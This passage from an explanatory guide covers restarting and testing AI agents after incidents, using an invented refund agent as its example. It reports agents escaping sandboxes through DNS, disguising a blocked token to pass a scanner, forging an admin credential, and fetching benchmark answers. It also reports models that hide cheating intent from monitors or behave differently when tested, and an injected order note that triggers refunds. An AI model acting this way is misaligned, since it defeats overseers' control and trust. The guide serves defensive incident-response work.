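Symptoms can also stop for reasons unrelated to the response. If a planted order note caused the refunds, they may have paused because nobody was asking about that order, or because the attacker was waiting for the retailer to relax. Some harm also takes weeks to discover. OpenAI took 54 days, until 11 August 2026, to discover that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Anyone judging by known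 incidents would have missed it during that time.

People can misread the signs too. Mediafax reports that OpenAI reviewed how it had interpreted some alerts and found that it had wrongly inferred that an agent had failed to get outside its isolated environment. The company had based this on the agent not obtaining the information it was seeking, but the agent's requests had reached outside services.

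### What a restart can rest on

A decision to restart can rest on three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it could mean for the refund agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is gone | Engineers traced the refunds to a planted note and changed the harness so that the agent no longer receives free-text notes | Bad refunds appear in tests with the note and stop after the change |
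| The fault remains, but something contains it | The agent may still attempt unrequested refunds, but a separate program blocks any refund without a matching request | Tests of that program, including attempts by unusual routes |
| Someone accepts the remaining risk | The finance director allows up to 20 refunds an hour without approval, knowing that all 20 could be wrong | An estimate of the possible loss, and authority to accept it |

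Most restarts combine these claims, and engineers can easily present containment as a repair. If the engineer deletes the second payment key from the configuration file, she has closed one route for sending money. She still doesn't know why the agent was sending it, so she would be wrong to report the problem as fixed.

Containment is often the strongest claim available, because a payment control is easier to test than a model. Unlike the other claims, acceptance depends on who bears the risk. The retailer can accept a risk to its own money, but it has no right to accept the risk that its customers' order histories might leak.

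### The recovery practice in the US guidance

One of the ten practices that US agencies published in October 2026 covers recovery. According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, operators should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

Responders first rebuild the system from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, software environment and tool configurations. Otherwise the restarted agent may inherit material left over from the incident. Axios reports that in one OpenAI test run, a model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. The refund agent's memory and files could hold similar leftovers.

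A version isn't verified just because it is older or official. Thursday's prompt may contain the same fault as Friday's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. An operator who rebuilt from the latest official release that spring would have reinstalled the flaw.

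Operators also patch or report any weakness the agent exploited. They then check that the monitors, logs, permissions, shutdown mechanisms and limits on outside connections all work. A shutdown test must continue until the agent has stopped, as an incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows. An agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer started work three minutes after the detection. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

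A test that ended with the alert would have passed, so the retailer should send a fake unmatched refund through a test account and measure the time until the agent's next tool call fails.

The next check is whether the new controls would have caught the incident, which responders can test by replaying it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a replay. During limited use inside the company, a model built to work alone for very long periods had repeatedly evaded restrictions. For instance, when a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause a session.

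OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One action they missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on one part of a server. The command timed out before it ran. It might have done little damage anyway, but a severity rating shouldn't depend on whether a command happens to time out.

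OpenAI adds that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore not have tested the safeguards. The retailer can avoid this problem by feeding Sunday's recorded tool calls directly into its new refund check, which should block every unmatched refund. Rerunning the agent on Sunday's conversations would separately test the agent itself.

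A replay also covers only the routes used last time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. The September agent got out through DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. So the retailer should also test routes through a second payment key, a batch program and store credit.

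Finally, operators document the decision and the risk they have accepted, and write an incident report. The Vanguard USA adds that work should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Leaders have the authority to accept a loss, but they are under pressure to end an expensive pause. An outside reviewer could partly correct for that pressure. Redwood Research, which has offered to review AI companies' safety claims, thinks it is valuable for outsiders to hold companies accountable for whether their evidence supports what they say about risk.

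### When more training is the repair

The agencies warn that recovering from an incident during training could reinforce the behaviour that led to it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Both can happen in reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

If an agent gets a high score by bypassing a network limit and finding the answer to its task outside, training may make the bypass more likely. Developers who resume from a copy of the model saved after that training keep whatever it learned. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found evidence that the company's own training may have inadvertently contributed.

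Punishing a behaviour can also teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning trace. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its trace, so anyone relying on the traces would have thought the repair had worked.

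After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, although it said the scoring had already correctly penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that the company planned a new run with further alignment measures and tests. This avoids building on a model with a known problem, but the new model could learn the same habit if it trains on similar tasks, so it needs its own evidence that it is safe.

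A company that only rents a model can make a similar mistake with a prompt. If the retailer adds "never mention other payment keys", the agent's trace may no longer show the engineer that it has found one. She would do better to remove the keys and let the agent keep mentioning any it finds. Whoever makes the repair should also set aside some test conversations and at least one monitor, and use them only to check it.

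### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p) to the power n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 clean runs (exactly 2,995).

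| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 5,000 runs | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.005 | 1 |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million runs a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are clumsy apologies, but not if they are deleted databases.

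Showing that a known fault has become less common takes much less testing than showing that it is gone. If one in 50 test conversations produced an unrequested refund before the repair, 150 conversations without one afterwards are good evidence that the rate has fallen, but not that the fault is gone, since it could still occur once in 500 conversations.

A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would then need roughly 4,750 runs to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. A team under pressure may be tempted to make a small change and restart the count. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the changes do nothing, each batch of 3,000 runs still has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures, and the chance that at least one of ten batches has none is about 40 per cent. The team should therefore report every batch, including the ones that failed.

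The runs must also be independent. If an engineer runs 30 conversations 100 times each, she has 3,000 results but only 30 situations. This will probably catch a random fault in those conversations but could easily miss one that depends on an unusual order.

### Tests that differ from real use

The calculation applies only to the kinds of inputs that the tests include. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, ten of them with customers who paid with a gift card, and it wrongly refunds half of those ten. That is five bad refunds a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the test set contains no gift cards, the tests won't reveal the fault, no matter how many are run.

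A model that recognises tests creates a similar gap that is harder to close. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. Newer models may well do better.

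Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They could not rule out that part of this fall came from the model recognising the tests.

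In the more recent September incident at OpenAI, suspecting a test had the opposite effect and led the agent to look for a shortcut. According to Business Standard, the agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard searches. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from its offline copy of the web, then searched the decoded questions for the answer. Test recognition can therefore make results look better or worse than real use, so a responder can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

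A model's ability to recognise tests can also make a clean result much less informative. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the rest as it would with customers. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide no upper bound.

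The best remedy for both problems is to test on real work while containment stays in place. The retailer could return the agent to the chat but have a person approve each refund. The usual proportion of conversations would involve gift cards, and the agent would have few clues that anyone was testing it. If it served only one customer in 20, it would handle about 250 conversations a day and take 12 days to reach 3,000. The test would still miss a fault that appears only when nobody is approving the payments, so there is reason to keep a limit on refunds after the approvals end.

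### The pauses and restarts of 2026

The best-documented restarts of 2026 mostly concern the development and testing of models, not services for customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that research settings differ from customer use, partly because models in research may not have finished their safety training. Deciding whether to restart is still the same kind of decision in both settings, and these cases include dates and conditions that outsiders can examine.

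OpenAI disclosed the pause of its long-horizon model on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited internal access. Before restoring access, it had built tests from the observed failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, added a new monitor and given users more control. It had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since the restart. But it did not publish the number of replays or the number of runs after the restart, so nobody outside the company can calculate a bound on the failure rate. On the day of the announcement, the company also linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which showed that a good record in one setting had told it little about another.

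After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then considered each workload separately. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the paper was published on 18 August, pending smaller training runs and more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later noted that the pause had not halted all research.

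Restarting in parts is sensible, and the retailer could do the same by restoring order look-up before refunds. But containment takes resources to maintain. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet. A month later, an agent reached a chatbot through a single gap in the DNS filtering. Either the design had missed that route or the training environment did not yet follow the design.

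OpenAI responded to the September incident by pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The pause has ended. Training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

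During red-teaming in those 11 days, OpenAI's test agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured OpenAI services. OpenAI reports that it fixed these problems before restarting. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than having found no route at all. The Straits Times adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately reported several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

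The October restart therefore relies mainly on containment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models now train on an offline copy of web material. OpenAI plans to continue this way until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. Without that, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI is reconnecting the models too soon.

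The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated its conditions for restarting in advance. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while evaluations run, and a review of how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Readers can compare the changes AISI promised with those it reported, though AISI listed controls to install without setting a failure rate to achieve.

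OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is useful after a restart because its assumptions are written down. The one in force in September relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent disproved the first. The second looked weaker once OpenAI found that its monitors had rated the severity of some similar cases too low.

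The retailer could write its restart decision in the same way. The entries here are invented.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| What resumes | Chat and order look-up for everyone. Refunds, with a person approving each one for the first 3,000 conversations and a limit of 20 an hour after that |
| Ground | Contained. Nobody has established the cause |
| Assumptions | The agent can reach only one payment key. The comparison program checks every refund before payment. The stop control works within a minute |
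| Accepted risk | Up to 20 wrong refunds an hour, or about $28,600 |
| Decided by | The finance director, after the incident commander's advice |
| Withdraw refunds again if | Any assumption fails, or any unmatched refund goes out |

If the comparison program stops reporting on Thursday, whoever is on call can remove the refund tool immediately, without first showing that the old fault has returned.

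## Testing, updating and automating a runbook

Nobody has tested the illustrative runbook for the refund agent. Its first step works only if the engineer's account has permission to revoke the payment key, and step 9 works only if the host's console actually ends every session. The retailer could check both before the next incident instead of finding out during it.

### How nuclear plants check a procedure

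In December 1982 the NRC wrote to US nuclear plants requiring each to submit a "procedures generation package", according to its *Task HF4*. The NRC's *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2014), a draft revision of its staff's review criteria, describes the package as containing technical guidelines based on an analysis of the plant's possible accidents, a writer's guide, a programme for verifying and validating the procedures, and a programme for training operators to use them.

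Plant staff verify a procedure by confirming that it is technically correct and that they can complete it. They walk through it on a plant simulator or in the plant itself, and hold a tabletop discussion instead only where a walk-through is impossible. They validate the procedure by using it on the simulator together with the plant's other systems. These criteria are not regulations, and a plant may propose another method if it explains why that method is good enough.

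Having such a programme did not guarantee good procedures. In 1989 the NRC reported that inspections of 29 plants had still found numerous problems. Most came from weaknesses in the writers' guides, in how plants produced and checked the procedures, and in training.

The retailer could check its runbook in the same order with much less work. An engineer who didn't write the runbook would first compare each step with the list of accounts, the system diagrams and the payment provider's manual. She might notice that someone had renamed the key. The person on call would then walk through the steps, opening every console with her own account and revoking a spare key. The person on call might discover that her account can see keys but can't revoke them, which nobody could have learned by reading the runbook.

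Finally, someone who had never seen the runbook would use it in a simulated incident while its author watched silently. This might reveal that the provider's screen doesn't show which refunds match a request, so a responder can't answer the question in step 4.

### What an AI incident simulator has to reproduce

A simulator for the refund agent needs a copy of the agent with the same model version, prompt, harness and memory. It also needs a fake payment provider with the real one's delays. If refunds stopped the instant a responder revoked the key, she would wrongly conclude that revoking it stops queued payments. Ordinary refunds should continue in the background so she has to pick out the bad ones. The simulator should also include the other alerts an incident would trigger. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX were flawed because they left out the alarms that accompanied the fault. Someone should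 also play a manager who interrupts with a phone call and the host's support line, which takes ten minutes to answer.

The agent's behaviour is the hardest part of an incident to reproduce in an exercise. A recording of Sunday's tool calls is the same every time, but it does not react when the responder revokes the agent's key. A live model does react, but it may not misbehave during the exercise.

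A script with branches is probably the best compromise for most trials. For example, if the responder revokes the first key, the scripted agent starts using a second one seven minutes later. The trainer can also run the script with identical early signs but two different causes, such as a planted order note and a prompt edit. If the runbook really starts from symptoms, responders should contain the incident in both cases. The script includes only the escape routes its author thought of, so the retailer should also run some trials with a live model.

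### A field test of security playbooks

Security teams were using playbooks widely before researchers had much evidence on whether they worked. *How Ready is Your Ready* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) studied two organisations that protected trade secrets worth millions of dollars and had not used playbooks before. Twelve employees wrote two playbooks each, one for a password-guessing attack and one for the misuse of a valid account. They followed NIST's incident handling guide for one playbook and IACD for the other. IACD is a method that produces a flowchart and was developed with US government agencies. Writing a playbook took 42 minutes on average with the NIST guide and 33 with IACD.

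Three experienced security managers assessed the 24 playbooks and judged 11 too thin for real use. More experienced employees did not write noticeably better ones. Many playbooks omitted whom to contact, or steps the writer had probably thought too obvious to mention, such as checking whether an alert was a false alarm. A few relied too heavily on automation. For instance, automatically disabling every account under attack could lock out the administrators who were supposed to respond.

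One of the organisations then adopted two of the highest-rated playbooks. An insider staged three attacks without warning, and the researchers followed how staff responded.

| Exercise | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, password guessing | Two people noticed after 10 and 12 minutes, and each finished within an hour of noticing | One person missed the alert at least 19 times over 14 days, then needed about four hours |
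| January 2020, account misuse | One person finished in 65 minutes | The same junior technician had still not noticed after 11 days, when the researchers ended the exercise |
| March 2020, account misuse, with revised playbooks | Nobody took part | Two people noticed after three and five minutes, and finished in 90 and 104 minutes |

Before the March exercise, the staff added click-by-click instructions, exact commands, clear titles, a table of contents and notes on what to report to whom. They also talked through both attacks, and junior staff got more help from senior colleagues. One of the two people in the March exercise had joined only two weeks earlier.

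The improvement is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to any one change, because the organisation changed the playbooks, the practice and the mentoring at the same time. The other participant in March had also already been through both earlier exercises. Stevens and colleagues do not generalise from five people at one organisation. They counted any response under 140 minutes as a success, based on an estimate of how long attackers need to spread through a network. At $200,000 an hour, the refund agent would cost the retailer about $467,000 in 140 minutes.

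The exercises also show that experienced and junior staff need different amounts of detail. One experienced responder said that after a certain point he knew what to do and the playbook only slowed him down, while the junior technician wanted far more detail. A runbook can serve both if each step has a short instruction, with the exact clicks in a linked note. Stevens and colleagues also recommend stating the purpose of each step, so that people can use their initiative.

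More detail in the runbook would not have helped the junior technician in December, who did not recognise the alert on an unfamiliar dashboard and so did not open a runbook at first. The technician later read both runbooks to work out which applied. The retailer could avoid both problems by putting the right runbook's title and a link to it in the alert.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an invented incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes the 60-minute role-plays that In-Q-Tel runs about a fictional AI system. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool. The tool is assessing whether a video is genuine, and the answer has grave geopolitical consequences.

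A story like this makes participants practice decisions that a technical test would not cover. They can't simply repair the tool, because finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. They have to decide whether anyone may rely on its verdict in the meantime, and who should tell the people already relying on it. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan states what to do with the system during those weeks. Her list of topics for a response policy also includes when to watch a system and when to intervene.

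For the retailer, a facilitator could describe the 140 refunds and then reveal one fact every five minutes. The finance director might learn that nobody has agreed who can order a full stop, or that the support team has no way to pay a refund by hand.

Participants in a tabletop exercise don't have to find a console, though, or wait for a key to stop working. A participant who announces "I revoke the payment key" succeeds in the exercise even if her account lacks the permission. The facilitator also sets the pace of the discussion, whereas a real agent would keep acting while people talked. In-Q-Tel's slides include no results from the exercises, so they don't show that participants later respond better. A tabletop exercise is most useful for deciding who has authority and how to handle communications before the retailer spends money on a simulator.

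### What to measure

A retailer that runs drills should record more than whether the team succeeded. Four measures cover most of what a runbook is meant to improve.

| Measure | How to count it for the refund agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | Minutes from the first unmatched refund to the last one, noting when someone noticed the problem | A team can look fast by stopping everything at once |
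| Critical steps missed | Steps that experts agreed on before the drill and nobody completed | A team can complete a poor list perfectly |
| Wrong branches taken | Times the responder went to one step when the readings called for another | Some readings may fit two branches |
| Unnecessary shutdowns | Full stops in drills where a narrower action would have worked, or where nothing was wrong | A stop may have been reasonable on the signs visible at the time |

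Recording when someone first noticed the incident matters because slow detection and slow response need different remedies. In the December exercise, about 335 hours passed between the start of the attack and the junior technician's report, but the response took only about four hours, so faster investigation steps would have saved almost no time.

Some drills should be false alarms. If every drill contains a real fault, responders learn that stopping the agent is always right, and the retailer can't measure how often they shut it down unnecessarily. Whoever scores the drill should judge a shutdown by what the responder could see at the time, not by the hidden cause that only the trainer knew.

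A few drills can reveal defects but can't show that a runbook is reliable. If ten independent drills produce no wrong branch, wrong branches could still occur in up to about 26 per cent of drills, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To find out whether the runbook helps, the retailer would also need some teams to work without it, as in the medical simulation trials.

### Why AI runbooks go out of date

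Guides for ordinary software already go out of date. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides. An internal study of users' complaints found that 32 per cent concerned missing information, 13 per cent broken links and 11 per cent incorrect instructions.

For *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers and engineers examined 92 of the company's frequently used guides line by line. Unclear or imprecise instructions, including conditions that nobody could measure, made up 37 per cent of the defects. Another 27 per cent were problems with database queries, often because a writer had left in a fixed value, such as a time range, from an earlier incident. A responder who copied a query with an old time range would retrieve data from the wrong period.

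A runbook for an AI system can also go out of date when the model, its tools or its permissions change, even though the runbook's text stays the same. A new model version might combine several refunds into one payment, so a fault that used to trigger the alert at 20 refunds would produce only five payments and not trigger it. A new tool for store credit would let the agent give away money that doesn't appear in the payment provider's record. A new permission might let the agent bypass the containment step.

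An annual review is too slow for this. If the runbook relies on eight components and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing in any month, the chance that at least one changes within six months is about 91 per cent. The retailer would do better to record which component each step relies on and retest the step when that component changes.

| Part of the runbook | What it relies on | Change that could break it | Test after the change |
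|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 20 unmatched refunds in ten minutes | One payment for each refund | The new model version combines payments | Replay a recorded fault and see whether the alert sounds |
| Step 1, revoke the key | The key's name and the engineer's permission | Someone replaces the key or changes her role | Revoke a spare key from the on-call account |
| Step 4, watch the record after five minutes | Queued payments finish within five minutes | The provider changes its queue | Send a test payment, revoke its key and time the result |
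| Step 6, search for extra keys | A complete list of the agent's keys | The agent gets a new tool or permission | Compare the list with every account the agent can open |
| Step 9, end all sessions | The host's stop control | A new harness lets tasks run in the background | Start a background task and try to stop it |

The retailer can keep these entries in the system where its engineers record changes. When someone proposes a new harness, the system would show that step 9 relies on the old one, and the release would wait until somebody had repeated the test. If the vendor offers a fixed version of the model, the retailer should ask for it, so that the vendor can't replace the model without a change appearing in the retailer's records.

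Only some changes need a full trial. The NRC asks plants to check any modified procedure and make sure it doesn't conflict with the others, but to validate it again only when the change substantially alters tasks that matter for safety. By that rule, a renamed key needs a desk check and one test, while the store-credit tool needs a new trial because the responder now has to watch two records at once.

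Someone must also be responsible for upkeep, and Brennen's policy topics include who will revise the procedures. A language model can help by checking the text for defects. Mao and colleagues built a checker of this kind that found 78 per cent of the problems people had labelled in the 92 guides, and 85 per cent of the problems it flagged were real. But a checker that reads only the text can't detect that somebody changed the engineer's permissions yesterday.

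### From displayed steps to software that acts

*A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers the use of AI to run IT systems, sorts assistance with repairs into five levels of increasing automation: answering an operator's questions, suggesting a solution, recommending a command, writing a script, and running the script automatically. For a runbook, the practical choice is between four arrangements.

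| Arrangement | What happens at step 1 | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed steps | A screen shows the instruction to revoke the key | Finds the console and revokes the key |
| Machine-readable workflow | The workflow contains the exact command and the check that follows it | Approves the command, or lets it run under a rule agreed beforehand |
| Software that proposes | A program reads the alerts and recommends revoking the key | Decides whether to accept the recommendation |
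| Software that acts | A program revokes the key and continues | Watches the result and intervenes if necessary |

Most playbooks are ordinary text or diagrams. Shaked (2022) describes free-form playbooks as prone to error, often verbose and hard to follow in a real response. CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a standard for writing playbooks that both people and machines can read. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) lists the main components of a CACAO playbook: workflow steps that determine which commands run and in what order, the commands, the "targets" that carry them out, descriptive information, rules for handling and sharing, and room for extensions.

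In the refund runbook, the command in step 1 would revoke the key "refund-agent", and the target would be the payment provider's system. The workflow would then check the key's status and either continue or alert the engineer. Because each command and target is a separate entry, a program could test every night that the key still exists under that name. A company could also use another company's workflow, but it would have to substitute its own keys and contacts.

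CACAO makes the execution of a playbook more consistent, but the playbook's author still has to decide what should happen. If a branch is wrong, an automated workflow will follow it faster than a person would. Converting old playbooks also takes considerable work, and Sleeba C and Nath point out that the executable version can drift from the diagram or text it came from. If an engineer fixes a command after an incident and nobody updates the written playbook, the two versions will differ the next time someone has to take over by hand.

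### How well language models assist responders

Language models could help a responder in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. The best results come from models that follow an existing guide. Mao and colleagues built such a system at Microsoft. Before any incident, it turns a guide into a map of steps and branches, which the people who wrote the guide check. It also stores the guide's database queries as templates, so the model only fills in details such as the time. During an incident, a scheduling program gives the model one step at a time.

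They tested the system on 80 past incidents and 15 guides. A run succeeded only if its route through the guide and its conclusion both matched those of human experts. Using GPT-4.1, now an old model, the system succeeded in about 94 per cent of runs. Two general-purpose agent designs that used the same model and guides achieved 71 and 80 per cent. Those agents often stopped halfway, wrote faulty queries or carried out the wrong steps. Much of the gain therefore came from the map and templates rather than the model.

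Experienced engineers had thoroughly revised the 15 guides before the test, so the result applies to guides in good condition. The test also measured how well the system followed a guide, not whether a responder had the right guide. Monitors from more than 70 teams now trigger a prototype hundreds of times a week, and Mao and colleagues report that the median time to mitigate an incident has fallen by about 34 per cent. They don't describe a comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. The prototype mostly reads logs and measurements, and engineers review its conclusions before changing anything.

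Models have done less well at writing new guides. Unnikrishnan and colleagues built a program that drafts them from engineers' comments on past incidents. To prevent invented commands, the program may include a command only if it appears verbatim in one of those comments. If an engineer mentioned restarting a service but didn't give the command, the program must mark the command as missing in the draft.

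Of 26 engineers who rated the drafts, 62 per cent rated them positively for clarity, 42 per cent for factual accuracy and 23 per cent for completeness. Only 19 per cent were satisfied overall. The copying rule can stop a model from making up a command, but a real command can still be out of date, meant for a different fault or in the wrong place. For now, such a draft is a starting point for an engineer who knows the system, and it needs the same checks as any other runbook.

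Open-ended advice has the weakest evidence. Sleeba C and Nath survey tools that could help police officers in the first hour after a cyberattack. In a small demonstration, they asked the model DeepSeek, in five different wordings, whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware. Three of the answers were to turn it off, and two were not to do so immediately. They consider the second answer correct, because turning off the computer can destroy encryption keys and other evidence in its memory.

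Five selected answers from one model can't show how often this happens. Sleeba C and Nath also acknowledge that published guidance on ransomware conflicts, with only some advisories recommending an immediate shutdown, so the model may have learned from conflicting advice. But the demonstration suggests a quick test. The retailer could ask its assistant "Should I stop the agent?" and "Is it safe to leave the agent running?" in 20 wordings and count the contradictions.

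Sleeba C and Nath think the most practical choice for now is a system that looks up approved documents before answering. They cite one study in which access to such material raised the success rate of model-based response teams by 20 to 30 percentage points. These systems can still retrieve the wrong passage, and the survey did not test any of them with police officers.

### Speed against new kinds of error

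The value of an assistant depends on how much a minute is worth and how much harm a wrong suggestion does. Suppose containment would take the engineer 15 minutes alone, and an assistant cuts that by 34 per cent, as Microsoft's prototype did. At $200,000 an hour, the five minutes saved are worth about $17,000. If the assistant misleads her in 6 per cent of incidents, and each mistake adds an hour, the expected loss is $12,000. The assistant is worth using as long as it misleads her in fewer than 8.5 per cent of incidents. The 34 and 6 per cent figures come from a different kind of work, so the retailer would have to measure its own.

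The calculation also shows where an assistant is most useful. The engineer can revoke the payment key from memory faster than she could type a question. Searching thousands of log lines for a second key takes her much longer, and if the assistant finds one, she can check that it exists. She can't as easily check a result of "no other keys found", so that result alone should not end the search.

Over-reliance is harder to measure. Neither of the Microsoft studies tested how often engineers accept a wrong conclusion. An engineer who has seen 50 correct suggestions may approve the next one without reading it, much as pilots answer a checklist item by habit. The retailer could test this by having the assistant give wrong suggestions in a few drills and counting how often responders notice. It could also have the engineer write down her own interpretation of the payment provider's record before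 the assistant shows its recommendation.

The safest way to prevent invented steps is to have the model choose a step by number and a separate program display the approved text. The model could still pick the wrong step, but it couldn't make one up. It would also be less helpful in situations the runbook doesn't cover, where the engineer may want ideas. If the model does suggest any, the screen should mark them as untested and keep them apart from the approved steps.

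An assistant may also share the faults of the system it is helping to investigate, just as a refund checker built on the agent's own model would. An instruction planted in an order note could reach the assistant through the logs, even if the assistant and the agent use different models. If the vendor's service fails, or the retailer has to suspend the model everywhere, the assistant will be unavailable when the engineer needs it.

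The retailer should therefore choose an assistant from another model family, host it separately and give it read-only access to copies of the logs, with none of the agent's keys. These precautions make shared faults less likely, but the planted note could still mislead both models. The engineer should keep the payment provider's record on her own screen, where she can read it without the assistant's summary. She also needs a copy of the runbook that opens without either model, and at least one drill a year with the assistant switched off.
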